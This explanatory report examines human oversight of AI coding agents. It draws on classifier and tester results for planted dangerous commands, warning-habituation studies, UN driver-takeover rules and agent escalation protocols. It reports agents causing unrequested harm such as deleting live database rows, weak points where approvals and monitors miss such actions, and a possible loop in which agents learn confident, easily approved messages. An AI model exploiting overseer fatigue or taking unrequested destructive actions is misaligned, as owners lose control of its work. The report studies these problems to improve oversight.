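| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

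Adding a tester's review to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier caught but 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably hard for both. An owner trying to catch what the automatic check misses will mostly be looking at difficult cases.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline explains only part of the problem, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who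 clicked fastest.

People looking after their own live database would probably be more careful than these testers. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for the classifier to catch than the database agent's wipe, which is dangerous only if the address is the live database's. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Each tester faced only one planted command, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, even people who caught the planted commands five times as often as these testers would have caught 68%, well below the classifier's 89%.

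Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The engineer at Gusto who turns auto mode off for live infrastructure, for example, is using manual approval for riskier work, which can raise the rate of harm in manual sessions. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

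Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, although its own results seem to contradict this advice. The experiment didn't test people who see few prompts or people who have a lot to lose, and an owner who switches to manual approval for one short, important job is both.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% and someone who read nothing would approve 100%. The experiment is more informative than the usage data because a planted dangerous command can distinguish between these two reviewers.

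Approvals are also a poor record of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that stops prompting because someone has approved the same action ten times could be treating fatigue as permission for future actions.

Users' settings suggest that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks altogether.

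*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so a developer who reads the whole prompt still doesn't know what they are approving.

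Careful people also let prompts through. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, from reading secret files to using the internet. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The developers were reporting their own habits, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. But the results give little reason to think that telling people to be careful would solve the problem.

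Some people who stop reading prompts may be supervising the agent in another way. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approve all the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the same usage data show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can catch a slow drift away from the task, but it can't catch a deletion that takes nine seconds.

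### Why plans get more pushback

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. Plans and prompts differ in several ways that could explain this gap, so it doesn't by itself show that people review plans more carefully. A plan usually comes once, before the work, while prompts can come dozens or hundreds of times a day. The plan describes the whole job, whereas a prompt may show a single line of code. Changing a plan is easy because the agent hasn't started, but refusing a command can stall a half-finished job.

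People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Many rejected plans may therefore have been safe but not what the user wanted. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changing, people who review both equally carefully would produce these figures.

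*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the effect of what prompts contain, because it holds the number of requests constant. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in a simple prompt shows that the request breaks the user's instructions.

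The researchers compared four designs, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

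Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last design had the best results, but its advantage over the log could be due to chance. People using either of the two most detailed designs found the work much more demanding than those who saw a short description.

These volunteers were less tired than a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the day, and had far more reason to be suspicious because half the requests were unsafe. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best design. Each prompt in that design took 33 seconds, so 100 a day would take an owner 55 minutes. Fuller prompts are therefore practical only in small numbers, and an owner who gets 100 will probably go back to skimming.

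Many products combine frequent prompts with very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, but most approval prompts show a raw command on one line. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected file changes were also more careful about approving four of the seven kinds of action, though the survey can't show which habit led to the other. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could undo the action, which would help an owner decide which prompts need the full 33 seconds.

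But a good plan can't replace a check at the dangerous step. The owner might approve a plan to "reset the test database", and the agent might follow it exactly while connected to the live database. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents partly by planning with them, but also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that people review requests better when they get fewer of them and each contains more information. One of those requests should come just before the agent erases a database, and it should include the database's address and what the agent has checked.

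### How people get used to warnings

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal that repeats without consequence, and it can happen without a decision to ignore the signal. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears. When something similar appears later, the brain compares it with the model and responds less if they match. A changed warning matches less well, so it gets more attention.

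In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 25 people who repeatedly saw computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell with repetition, but it fell less when the warnings changed their appearance. Of the 12 variations they tried, the four that held attention best added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or grow.

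That experiment took place in a single session, but Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for five days, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention fell within each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it also declined from day to day. Warnings that varied in appearance again held attention better.

People in a scanner risk nothing by ignoring a warning, so the same researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Before each installation, they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and they had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. The warning's design stayed the same for roughly half the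 students and kept changing for the rest.

| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The warnings' appearance must have made a difference, because the researchers assigned the designs at random and the group with changing warnings became careless much more slowly. Students in both groups may also have reasonably worried less because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but since both groups had that experience, it doesn't explain the difference between them.

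Students also saw few warnings, fewer than five a day on average, or about 71 over the three weeks, and about a third of those listed a forbidden permission. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in one long session, and far fewer of them deserve a refusal. Cutting an owner's prompts from 100 a day to five would save time, but the owner might still get used to the ones that remain.

### When routine messages weaken rare warnings

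An owner can become habituated to a warning before ever seeing it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a small window showing their score. A different message replaced this window either after the first picture or after 14 of the routine windows. For most participants, it was one of four imitation Firefox browser messages, only two of which looked much like the score window.

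The table shows the share of people who clicked through each message, calculated from the odds the researchers report. About 60 people saw each message at each point.

| Message | Resembled the routine window | Clicked through when it came first | Clicked through after 14 routine windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install an add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |
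| Open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs) | No | 13% | 8% |

The result for the location request is fairly clear, while the one for the add-on is borderline. To check whether people were simply tired, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck. People responded to it about as slowly after 14 windows as at the start, so tiredness doesn't explain the faster clicking on the lookalikes. People may also have learned where to click, which would make them respond faster to windows of a similar shape. That habit would be just as harmful for an owner about to approve a deletion.

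A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It found that habituation spreads from ordinary notifications to security warnings, and that the effect is weaker when warnings look different or require a different response. It also reports that the spread is unconscious, so it may happen even when people can tell the two apart. An owner could therefore know that a deletion differs from a test run and still give the prompt too little attention.

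The best argument against making every agent's prompts look alike is that people would carry their inattention from one product to another, along with the knowledge that common signals are supposed to help them transfer. Suppose all products used the same window with the same "Approve" button. An owner who had clicked through 50 harmless requests from a shopping agent would then be less attentive when the database agent asked to delete something. Different designs might have limited this effect to the shopping agent.

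### Whether rare warnings could look the same

A possible reply is to standardise only the rare, serious warnings. Every product could reserve the same symbol and colour for warnings before an irreversible deletion. Companies could design routine requests however they liked, as long as the requests didn't resemble the serious warning.

The 2019 experiment supports part of this idea. Routine windows made people careless about the messages that resembled them but had no clear effect on how they treated the other two. The result doesn't suggest that a warning that looks different from routine messages would get less attention because another product uses it too.

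The field experiment is less encouraging, because students got used to a fixed warning even though they saw fewer than five a day. A shared design also means people see the same warning more often. If an owner has three agents and each raises two serious warnings a month, the owner would see a shared design six times a month, rather than three separate designs twice each. Six times a month is probably rare enough to prevent habituation, though nobody has measured how quickly people get used to warnings at that rate.

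Blocked actions may already be too frequent for all of them to trigger a reserved warning. At Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. If every block triggered the warning, an engineer who ran ten sessions a day would see it about once a day. Limiting it to narrower cases, such as irreversible loss of data that somebody needs, would make it rarer.

Companies would also have to avoid using the warning for less serious matters. In the San Francisco hospital, about four in five of the highest-ranked alarms were false. If developers put the reserved symbol on every deletion, including deletions of disposable copies, owners would soon learn to click through it in every product. So the warning would need the same list of actions and published reliability figures as any shared priority level.

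Changing a warning's design every time would slow habituation, but it would also make the warning harder to learn and easier for a malicious website to imitate. The symbol and wording could stay fixed while people respond with something other than an ordinary click. In Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance suggests asking people to make an unusual swipe or smash virtual glass with a hammer. Typing the database's name is more useful here than either gesture because it directs the owner's attention to the detail that could be wrong, and it would also help people who switch between products. It would lose much of this value if the owner had to do it ten times a day and started pasting the name.

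The case for a shared appearance is therefore reasonable for a few serious warnings but weak for permission prompts in general. Habituation is not a reason to avoid common fields or definitions, since prompts can contain the same information and look different.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Habituation to a warning can partly reverse overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about a longer-lasting loss. They argue that supervising agents erodes the attention, judgement and knowledge needed to do it well ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They largely blame design, because companies build agents to finish tasks quickly and leave users to check the results with few tools.

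In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their job, yet still have to step in when it fails, which is often when the job is hardest. An owner whose agent has repaired the database for a year may no longer know how the live and test copies differ. Such an owner couldn't judge whether to approve a repair, even after reading the prompt carefully.

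Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing that way, even if no developer intends it. Users would then find the messages easier to approve without thought, and their approvals would become even less informative. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and don't claim to have measured one.

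The evidence for lasting harm is also less direct than the evidence on prompts. Much of it comes from studies of chatbots, essay writing and older forms of automation, and from developers' own accounts. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a session, which fits the claim about attention, but one session can't show that anyone lost a skill.

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings.

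| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | The overseer records their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents the related changes together |
| Monitoring | The product plants known errors and checks whether the overseer catches them |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
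| Roles | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it |

The partial overnight recovery in Vance's studies gives some support for taking breaks, and Hossain's results support presenting related facts together. Other remedies suit companies better than individuals. The website's owner both approves the repair and benefits from it, so those roles can't be separated. People may also dislike the added friction of designs that make them think harder. Monitoring how quickly employees approve requests is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge performance.

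Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is still going on. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but say these may not solve the problem, because a tired reader may not use them and may trust a wrong explanation. Hossain's experiment supports both points, since fuller information more than halved the unsafe approvals but still left almost a quarter.

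Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and Anthropic's results suggest that these checks can catch far more than a person clicking through prompts. But if a classifier handles nearly everything, the owner gets less practice at recognising a bad command. With fewer prompts, owners may pay more attention to each one but know less about how to answer it.

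Planted errors could help with both problems. Anthropic's experiment used this technique and showed that a product can replace a prompt's text without running anything dangerous. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the maker turns another one in 100 into a test, owners should refuse about 11 times as many prompts. In the alarm experiments, people answered more often when more of the alarms were true, so owners might read more carefully too. They would also learn how many they had missed, which they can't tell from a 97% approval rate.

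## How vehicle rules script the return of control to a driver

Better prompts can improve an owner's answer, but the agent also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Regulators have had to set one for cars that drive themselves on motorways. A car may reach a situation it can't handle while the driver is looking at a screen, and at 130 km/h it can't wait for the driver to notice.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's help. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original rules limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) reports that 59 parties apply the regulation and describes a later supplement, which mainly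 concerns lane changes, not the return of control.

### What makes the car ask

A transition demand is the car's request that the driver take back control. The regulation lists the events that must trigger one.

| Event | When the demand must start |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
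| A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | As soon as the car detects it |
| The driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the seat belt | After more than one second out of the seat, or on unbuckling |
| The driver shows too few signs of being available | After at most 15 seconds of a separate warning |
| The driver brakes, accelerates or uses the indicator | Once the input is strong enough to rule out an accidental touch |

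To judge whether the driver is available, the car monitors signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must make a transition demand. In the worst case, the demand would come 45 seconds after the driver fell asleep, though a camera that detects closed eyes could shorten this delay.

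None of these triggers is a confidence level, so regulators didn't have to decide what "90% sure" means or whether two manufacturers calculate it the same way. But each manufacturer declares the types of situation in which its system will hand over control, so two approved cars might respond differently to the same rain.

### Ten seconds to respond

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h towards an exit where its driver has to take over, and the driver never responds. The table shows the sequence of events, including a stopping time calculated from the regulation's limits.

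| Seconds after the demand starts | What the car does | What the driver sees, hears or feels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps driving, and may slow down | A picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both |
| 4 at the latest | Keeps driving | A stronger warning that includes vibration |
| 10 at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | A more urgent signal, such as flashing red |
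| 13 at the earliest, in most cases | Changes lane if that leads to a safer place to stop | The urgent signal continues |
| About 19 | Comes to a standstill | The hazard lights stay on |

When the demand starts, the car's screens must also stop showing anything unrelated to driving. This removes a likely distraction and alerts a driver who was reading on the screen, because the page disappears.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a safer state. It stops where it can reduce the risk most at the time, which could be the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, its own lane. Any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. Except for brief moments, the car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

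These limits determine when the car must issue the demand to take over. If it keeps its speed for 10 seconds, it covers about 360 metres, and braking takes another 165, so the demand must start at least 525 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, 200 metres would be enough.

The 10-second minimum protects the driver from an abrupt stop while they are still putting something down or finding the wheel. The regulation sets no general maximum, although a planned event creates one. If the car or its system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

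The transition demand is for problems that can wait until the driver takes over. A system approved for 130 km/h must have sensors that reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. An obstacle that first appears at that range leaves no time for a 10-second handover, so the car has to be able to stop by itself.

### What counts as taking over

A transition demand ends only when the driver switches the system off or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

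If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand, the car must also confirm that they are attentive before handing over control, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can instead take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. They can also use a dedicated off switch, but its design must prevent accidental use, and the driver must have control of the steering when the system turns off.

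A click on "Approve" is much weaker evidence of attention. Typing the database's name before a deletion comes closer to the standard for drivers.

When the system switches off, the car must not automatically start another system that keeps steering or controlling speed. Otherwise the driver might take over, feel the car steering itself and conclude that the first system was still driving. If the car has stopped without the driver's help, it can't move again without manual input. The driver also has to restart the car before using the system again, so they can't ignore a demand to take over and let the system drive on until the next one.

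The car also logs each demand with its reason, the time and the software version. The log distinguishes planned events, unplanned events, system failures, several actions by the driver, and a driver who was absent, unbuckled or unavailable. Investigators must be able to retrieve the log even after a serious crash.

Explanatory text beside the picture is optional, so the driver may not see the reason. This works because the driver has to do the same thing whether the cause is roadworks or a broken sensor. An agent's owner needs to know the reason to choose the right response.

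### When the driver remains responsible

Many of the more familiar systems keep a car in its lane and control its speed but need the driver to watch the road throughout. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers these driver control assistance systems. Because the driver always remains responsible, the warnings are meant to keep the driver involved rather than to hand back responsibility.

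Above 10 km/h, the car must detect when the driver takes their hands off the wheel or looks away from the parts of the scene that matter for driving. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must escalate its warnings. The table gives the latest time for each stage under the regulation's original text, counted from when the driver disengages.

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
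|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request | 15 seconds, or 20 | 8 seconds |
| Alert to take direct control immediately | No separate limit | 13 seconds |
| Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 25 seconds, or 30 | 18 seconds |

A manufacturer may start with a later stage, skip stages or combine them. If the driver's inattention leads to more than one such automatic stop, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the journey.

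Regulation 157, which covers automated systems, sets an earliest time for the automatic stop, while Regulation 171, which covers assistance systems, sets a latest one. An automated system can keep driving while the person gets ready, so the greater danger is rushing them. With an assistance system, which may fail without detecting it, leaving the driver inattentive for too long is more dangerous. A time limit for agents would similarly depend on whether the agent can work safely while it waits.

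Regulation 171 also contains a close equivalent of the permission prompt, called the driver-confirmed manoeuvre. A car may propose a lane change if there is a good reason for it, and must give the driver enough time to confirm. If the driver doesn't confirm, the car stays in its lane. After the driver confirms, the car must still check that the lane is clear and that the reason for changing still exists.

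The last step would be useful for agents too. An owner might approve a database wipe, but before the agent runs it, somebody may change the address in the settings file or save new data to a copy that was empty. The agent should compare the current state with what the owner approved, and ask again if a relevant detail has changed.

### From confirmation to notice

Regulators have already relaxed some of these requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the first major amendment allowed systems to start manoeuvres themselves or to skip asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. A United Nations notice (2025) gives the amendment's start date as 26 September 2025.

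A second amendment goes further by letting cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers can take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the amendment in June 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records. The previous amendment took effect six months after countries received formal notice of it, so this one is unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026.

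GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to let cars withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. A revised version was due for a vote in November. China had objected that "highway-like" didn't fit its road classification, which shows that a threshold can depend on definitions that differ between countries.

These amendments resemble Claude Code's move from Manual mode to auto mode. In both cases, a person who used to approve individual actions now watches a system take many of them by itself. As a safeguard, Claude Code uses a second model to check the agent's actions, while the new driving rules rely heavily on checking where the driver is looking.

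ETSC objects that a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in its text that current monitoring can't directly detect this. Under the same text, a glance of just 200 milliseconds may count as looking back at the road, though manufacturers must have a way to deal with drivers who keep looking away.

Some evidence suggests that drivers pay less attention when they use these systems. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which experienced users were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with assistance on as with it off. It also cites Reagan and colleagues, who found that the longer drivers had used such a system, the more likely they became to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. These findings don't show how drivers behave under the new warnings, but they give regulators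 reason to be cautious about removing the request to hold the wheel.

The amendments also mean that cars built under the same regulation can behave differently. If a driver on a motorway takes their hands off the wheel but keeps watching the road, a car built to the original text must warn them within 10 seconds, while a newer one may stay silent. Someone who switches between the two could misread that silence, much as an owner could when switching between coding agents.

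### What manufacturers may choose

The two regulations standardise some layers much more tightly than others.

| Layer | What the rules fix | What the manufacturer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A picture of hands and a steering wheel in a transition demand, and the fields of each log entry | Any explanatory text beside the picture |
| Meaning | Separate requests for hands, eyes and direct control, and a transition demand that means "take over" | The exact wording |
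| Threshold | Time limits for hands and eyes, and triggers such as an unbuckled seat belt | Some of the situations that lead to a handover, and how the car judges availability |
| Appearance | The kinds of signal, such as visual with sound or vibration | The sounds, vibration patterns and layout, and many of the colours |
| Response | What counts as taking over, and an automatic stop if the driver doesn't | How the car chooses a stopping place, within limits |

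The rules are most detailed about responses and least strict about how signals look. While an automated system is active, for example, the car must display either a steering wheel or vehicle marked "A" or "AUTO", or a standard symbol from UN Regulation 121, which covers how manufacturers identify dashboard controls and warning lights. ISO 2575 is an international catalogue of such symbols. The car must also have an indication that the driver can notice at the edge of their vision, which the manufacturer can put in the instrument cluster or on the steering wheel.

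Where Regulation 157 gives an example of a visual signal, a manufacturer may use a different design if it is just as easy to perceive. The manufacturer has to document the evidence for this, and the technical service that tests the car for the authorities assesses it. This option has the same weakness as the hospital standard's option of using other alarm sounds, since testing one design can't show whether drivers will confuse it with another car's signal.

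The introduction to Regulation 171 seems to address the problem. It calls for a uniform standard for displays, messages and ways of overriding the system, so that drivers could safely use cars from different manufacturers. In October 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published a technical specification on a related subject, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management*.

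The regulation does require that drivers be able to tell unambiguously which system is on if a car has both an assistance system and an automated one. Confusing two warning sounds might delay a driver's response by a second or two, but a driver who wrongly thinks the automated system is on may stop watching the road altogether. For agents, the equivalent would be a standard way to show whether a person, another model or nothing is checking the agent's actions.

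### Rules before sale and reports afterwards

The United States relies more on enforcement after cars are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards don't appear to set a comparable timetable for returning control. But manufacturers must report crashes involving assisted or automated driving to NHTSA, the federal regulator, which can investigate and order recalls. NHTSA used the same kind of power to deal with the confusing gear levers, though only after hundreds of crashes.

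States add their own rules. According to the California DMV, the state's autonomous vehicle regulations apply to vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, where an automated system does the driving while it is on. Assistance systems such as those in Regulation 171 are Level 2, below that range.

ETSC points out that Europe has the opposite weakness. The European Union approves cars against detailed rules but has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted or automated driving. Rules applied before sale can keep bad designs from reaching drivers, and crash reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. A standard for agents would need both, because owners could misunderstand the request even if a company followed the required sequence exactly.

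### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers in experiments usually respond in much less than 10 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of a little under three seconds. People took longer if they had been holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. The effect of sound and vibration supports the rule that a transition demand can't be purely visual.

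The fallback exists for drivers who take much longer than average to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took about four and a half seconds on average when they had nothing else to do and about six when they had been reading, but the slowest took more than 20. Under Regulation 157, a car might have begun stopping before those drivers responded.

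A driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still not understand the traffic. These experiments don't show whether drivers do worse when they switch between manufacturers' displays, which would be the most useful comparison for evaluating common signals.

Nobody appears to have shown that the regulated sequence reduces crashes. This would be hard to test on public roads because every approved system has to follow the sequence, so there are no similar cars with different handovers to compare. A low crash rate could also come from a car driving well and rarely needing its driver, rather than from good handovers.

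Governments have asked for evidence about Regulation 171 as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that at a January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before changing the rules again. Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that the new versions added uses and weren't meant to correct safety problems. This explains why the rules changed, but not whether anyone had evaluated the earlier versions. The chair of the wider working party said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

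The forum adopted two major amendments within two years of the original regulation taking effect, whereas hospitals waited 17 years for better alarm sounds. Frequent revision makes it easier to replace a bad rule. But regulators may not know which rules are bad without data on how drivers respond, and drivers have to keep up with the changes.

### Seconds for a driver, hours for an overseer

The figure of 10 seconds is of little use to agent designers, because an agent's owner may have hours to answer. The method behind the 525 metres is more useful. The car works backwards from the point where it must have stopped, and asks the driver to take over early enough to leave time for the driver's response and the fallback.

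The database agent could do the same. Suppose the website may be offline between 2:00 and 4:00 in the morning. Rebuilding the database takes 40 minutes, and restoring the backup if the rebuild fails takes another 30, so the wipe must start by 2:50. If the owner gets half an hour to respond, the agent has to ask by 2:20. Asking the evening before, when the owner is awake, would be better.

The car also checks that a driver is available before it starts driving. Similarly, before starting a job that may require the owner's decision, an agent could ask when the owner will be reachable and leave the irreversible steps until then.

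A driver oversees one car, but a person may oversee many agents. Suppose ten agents ask for decisions at once and each waits up to 10 minutes. If each decision takes the overseer three minutes, three agents get an answer in time and the other seven use their fallbacks. A car can give its takeover warning priority over other warnings and clear its own screens, but an agent usually can't control requests from other companies' products. A deadline that works for one agent may therefore fail when several share an overseer.

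The person's task also differs. A driver who takes over can see the road and starts driving, while an overseer usually makes one decision and lets the agent continue. The driver-confirmed lane change is therefore a better model for most permission prompts than the transition demand, which is a closer match when an agent can't continue and a person has to finish the job. Unlike the driver, though, the overseer may have to understand hours of work they didn't watch to decide well.

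The most transferable part of Regulation 157 is a defined sequence that ends in a safer state even if nobody responds. Draft agent protocols already include timeouts, which set how long an agent waits, but someone still has to decide what state the agent should leave things in when the time runs out.

Pausing is the obvious choice for an agent, and it is safe before the wipe because the database is still intact. Pausing halfway through the rebuild would leave the website offline and customers unable to place orders. It might be safer to restore the backup and then stop, just as a car should try to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in a lane of fast traffic. The agent should therefore confirm that the backup works before the wipe, because without it there may be no safe way to stop afterwards.

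## Proposed common formats for agent escalation and the rules behind them

An agent that has to ask its owner a question by a set time needs a way to show the question on the owner's screen and return the answer to the program doing the work. Within one product, developers can build this however they like. Building it is harder when one company makes the agent, another runs the database and a third makes the owner's app, because all three have to handle the same message.

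### Questions in MCP and Agent2Agent

Two existing protocols include a basic way to ask for input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic started, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started and the Linux Foundation now oversees, lets agents from different developers give each other work.

In MCP, a tool can put a question to the user while it is handling an agent's command. This is the main part of a request that a database tool might send before a wipe, in the format of the protocol's November 2025 version:

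```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "message": "Wipe all 22 tables in database db-7?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "wipe": { "type": "boolean" } },
      "required": ["wipe"]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent's product turns this into a small form. The reply is marked "accept" if the owner submits the form, "decline" if they refuse and "cancel" if they close it without choosing. An owner who sets "wipe" to false and submits the form sends an "accept", which a carelessly written tool could treat as permission.

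The tool sends the question, so the owner gets it even if the agent has no doubts. But the question can't mention that the agent is only 80% sure of the address unless the agent has passed that on to the tool. If the product doesn't support such questions, the tool can't send one, and the tool's developer has to decide whether it should refuse the command or run it.

In A2A, an agent working on a task for another agent can set the task's state to "input required" and attach a message. The state is the same whether the agent needs a file name or approval to delete customer data. The agent that assigned the task may answer the question itself, so a person may never see it.

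Both protocols define part of the request format, but they don't specify how to express risk or doubt, when an agent must ask, how the request looks, or whether the wipe goes ahead if nobody answers. Shahid and colleagues designed CHAP partly because neither protocol defines how a person approves, overrides or escalates an agent's work.

### Confirming one action with CHEQ

A more detailed proposal for single actions comes from Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*. In their example, a user discusses business class and coach at length with a travel agent, then tells it to go ahead and book. The model misunderstands and books business class, which the user can't afford. CHEQ would prevent this as follows:

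1. The agent sends the booking to the airline's server.
2. The server recognises that an agent sent it and checks its rules, which might require confirmation for any flight over $100.
3. Instead of booking, the server replies with the address of a confirmation service.
4. The user's app opens that address, and the user logs in.
5. The confirmation service gets the flight, date and price from the airline and displays them.
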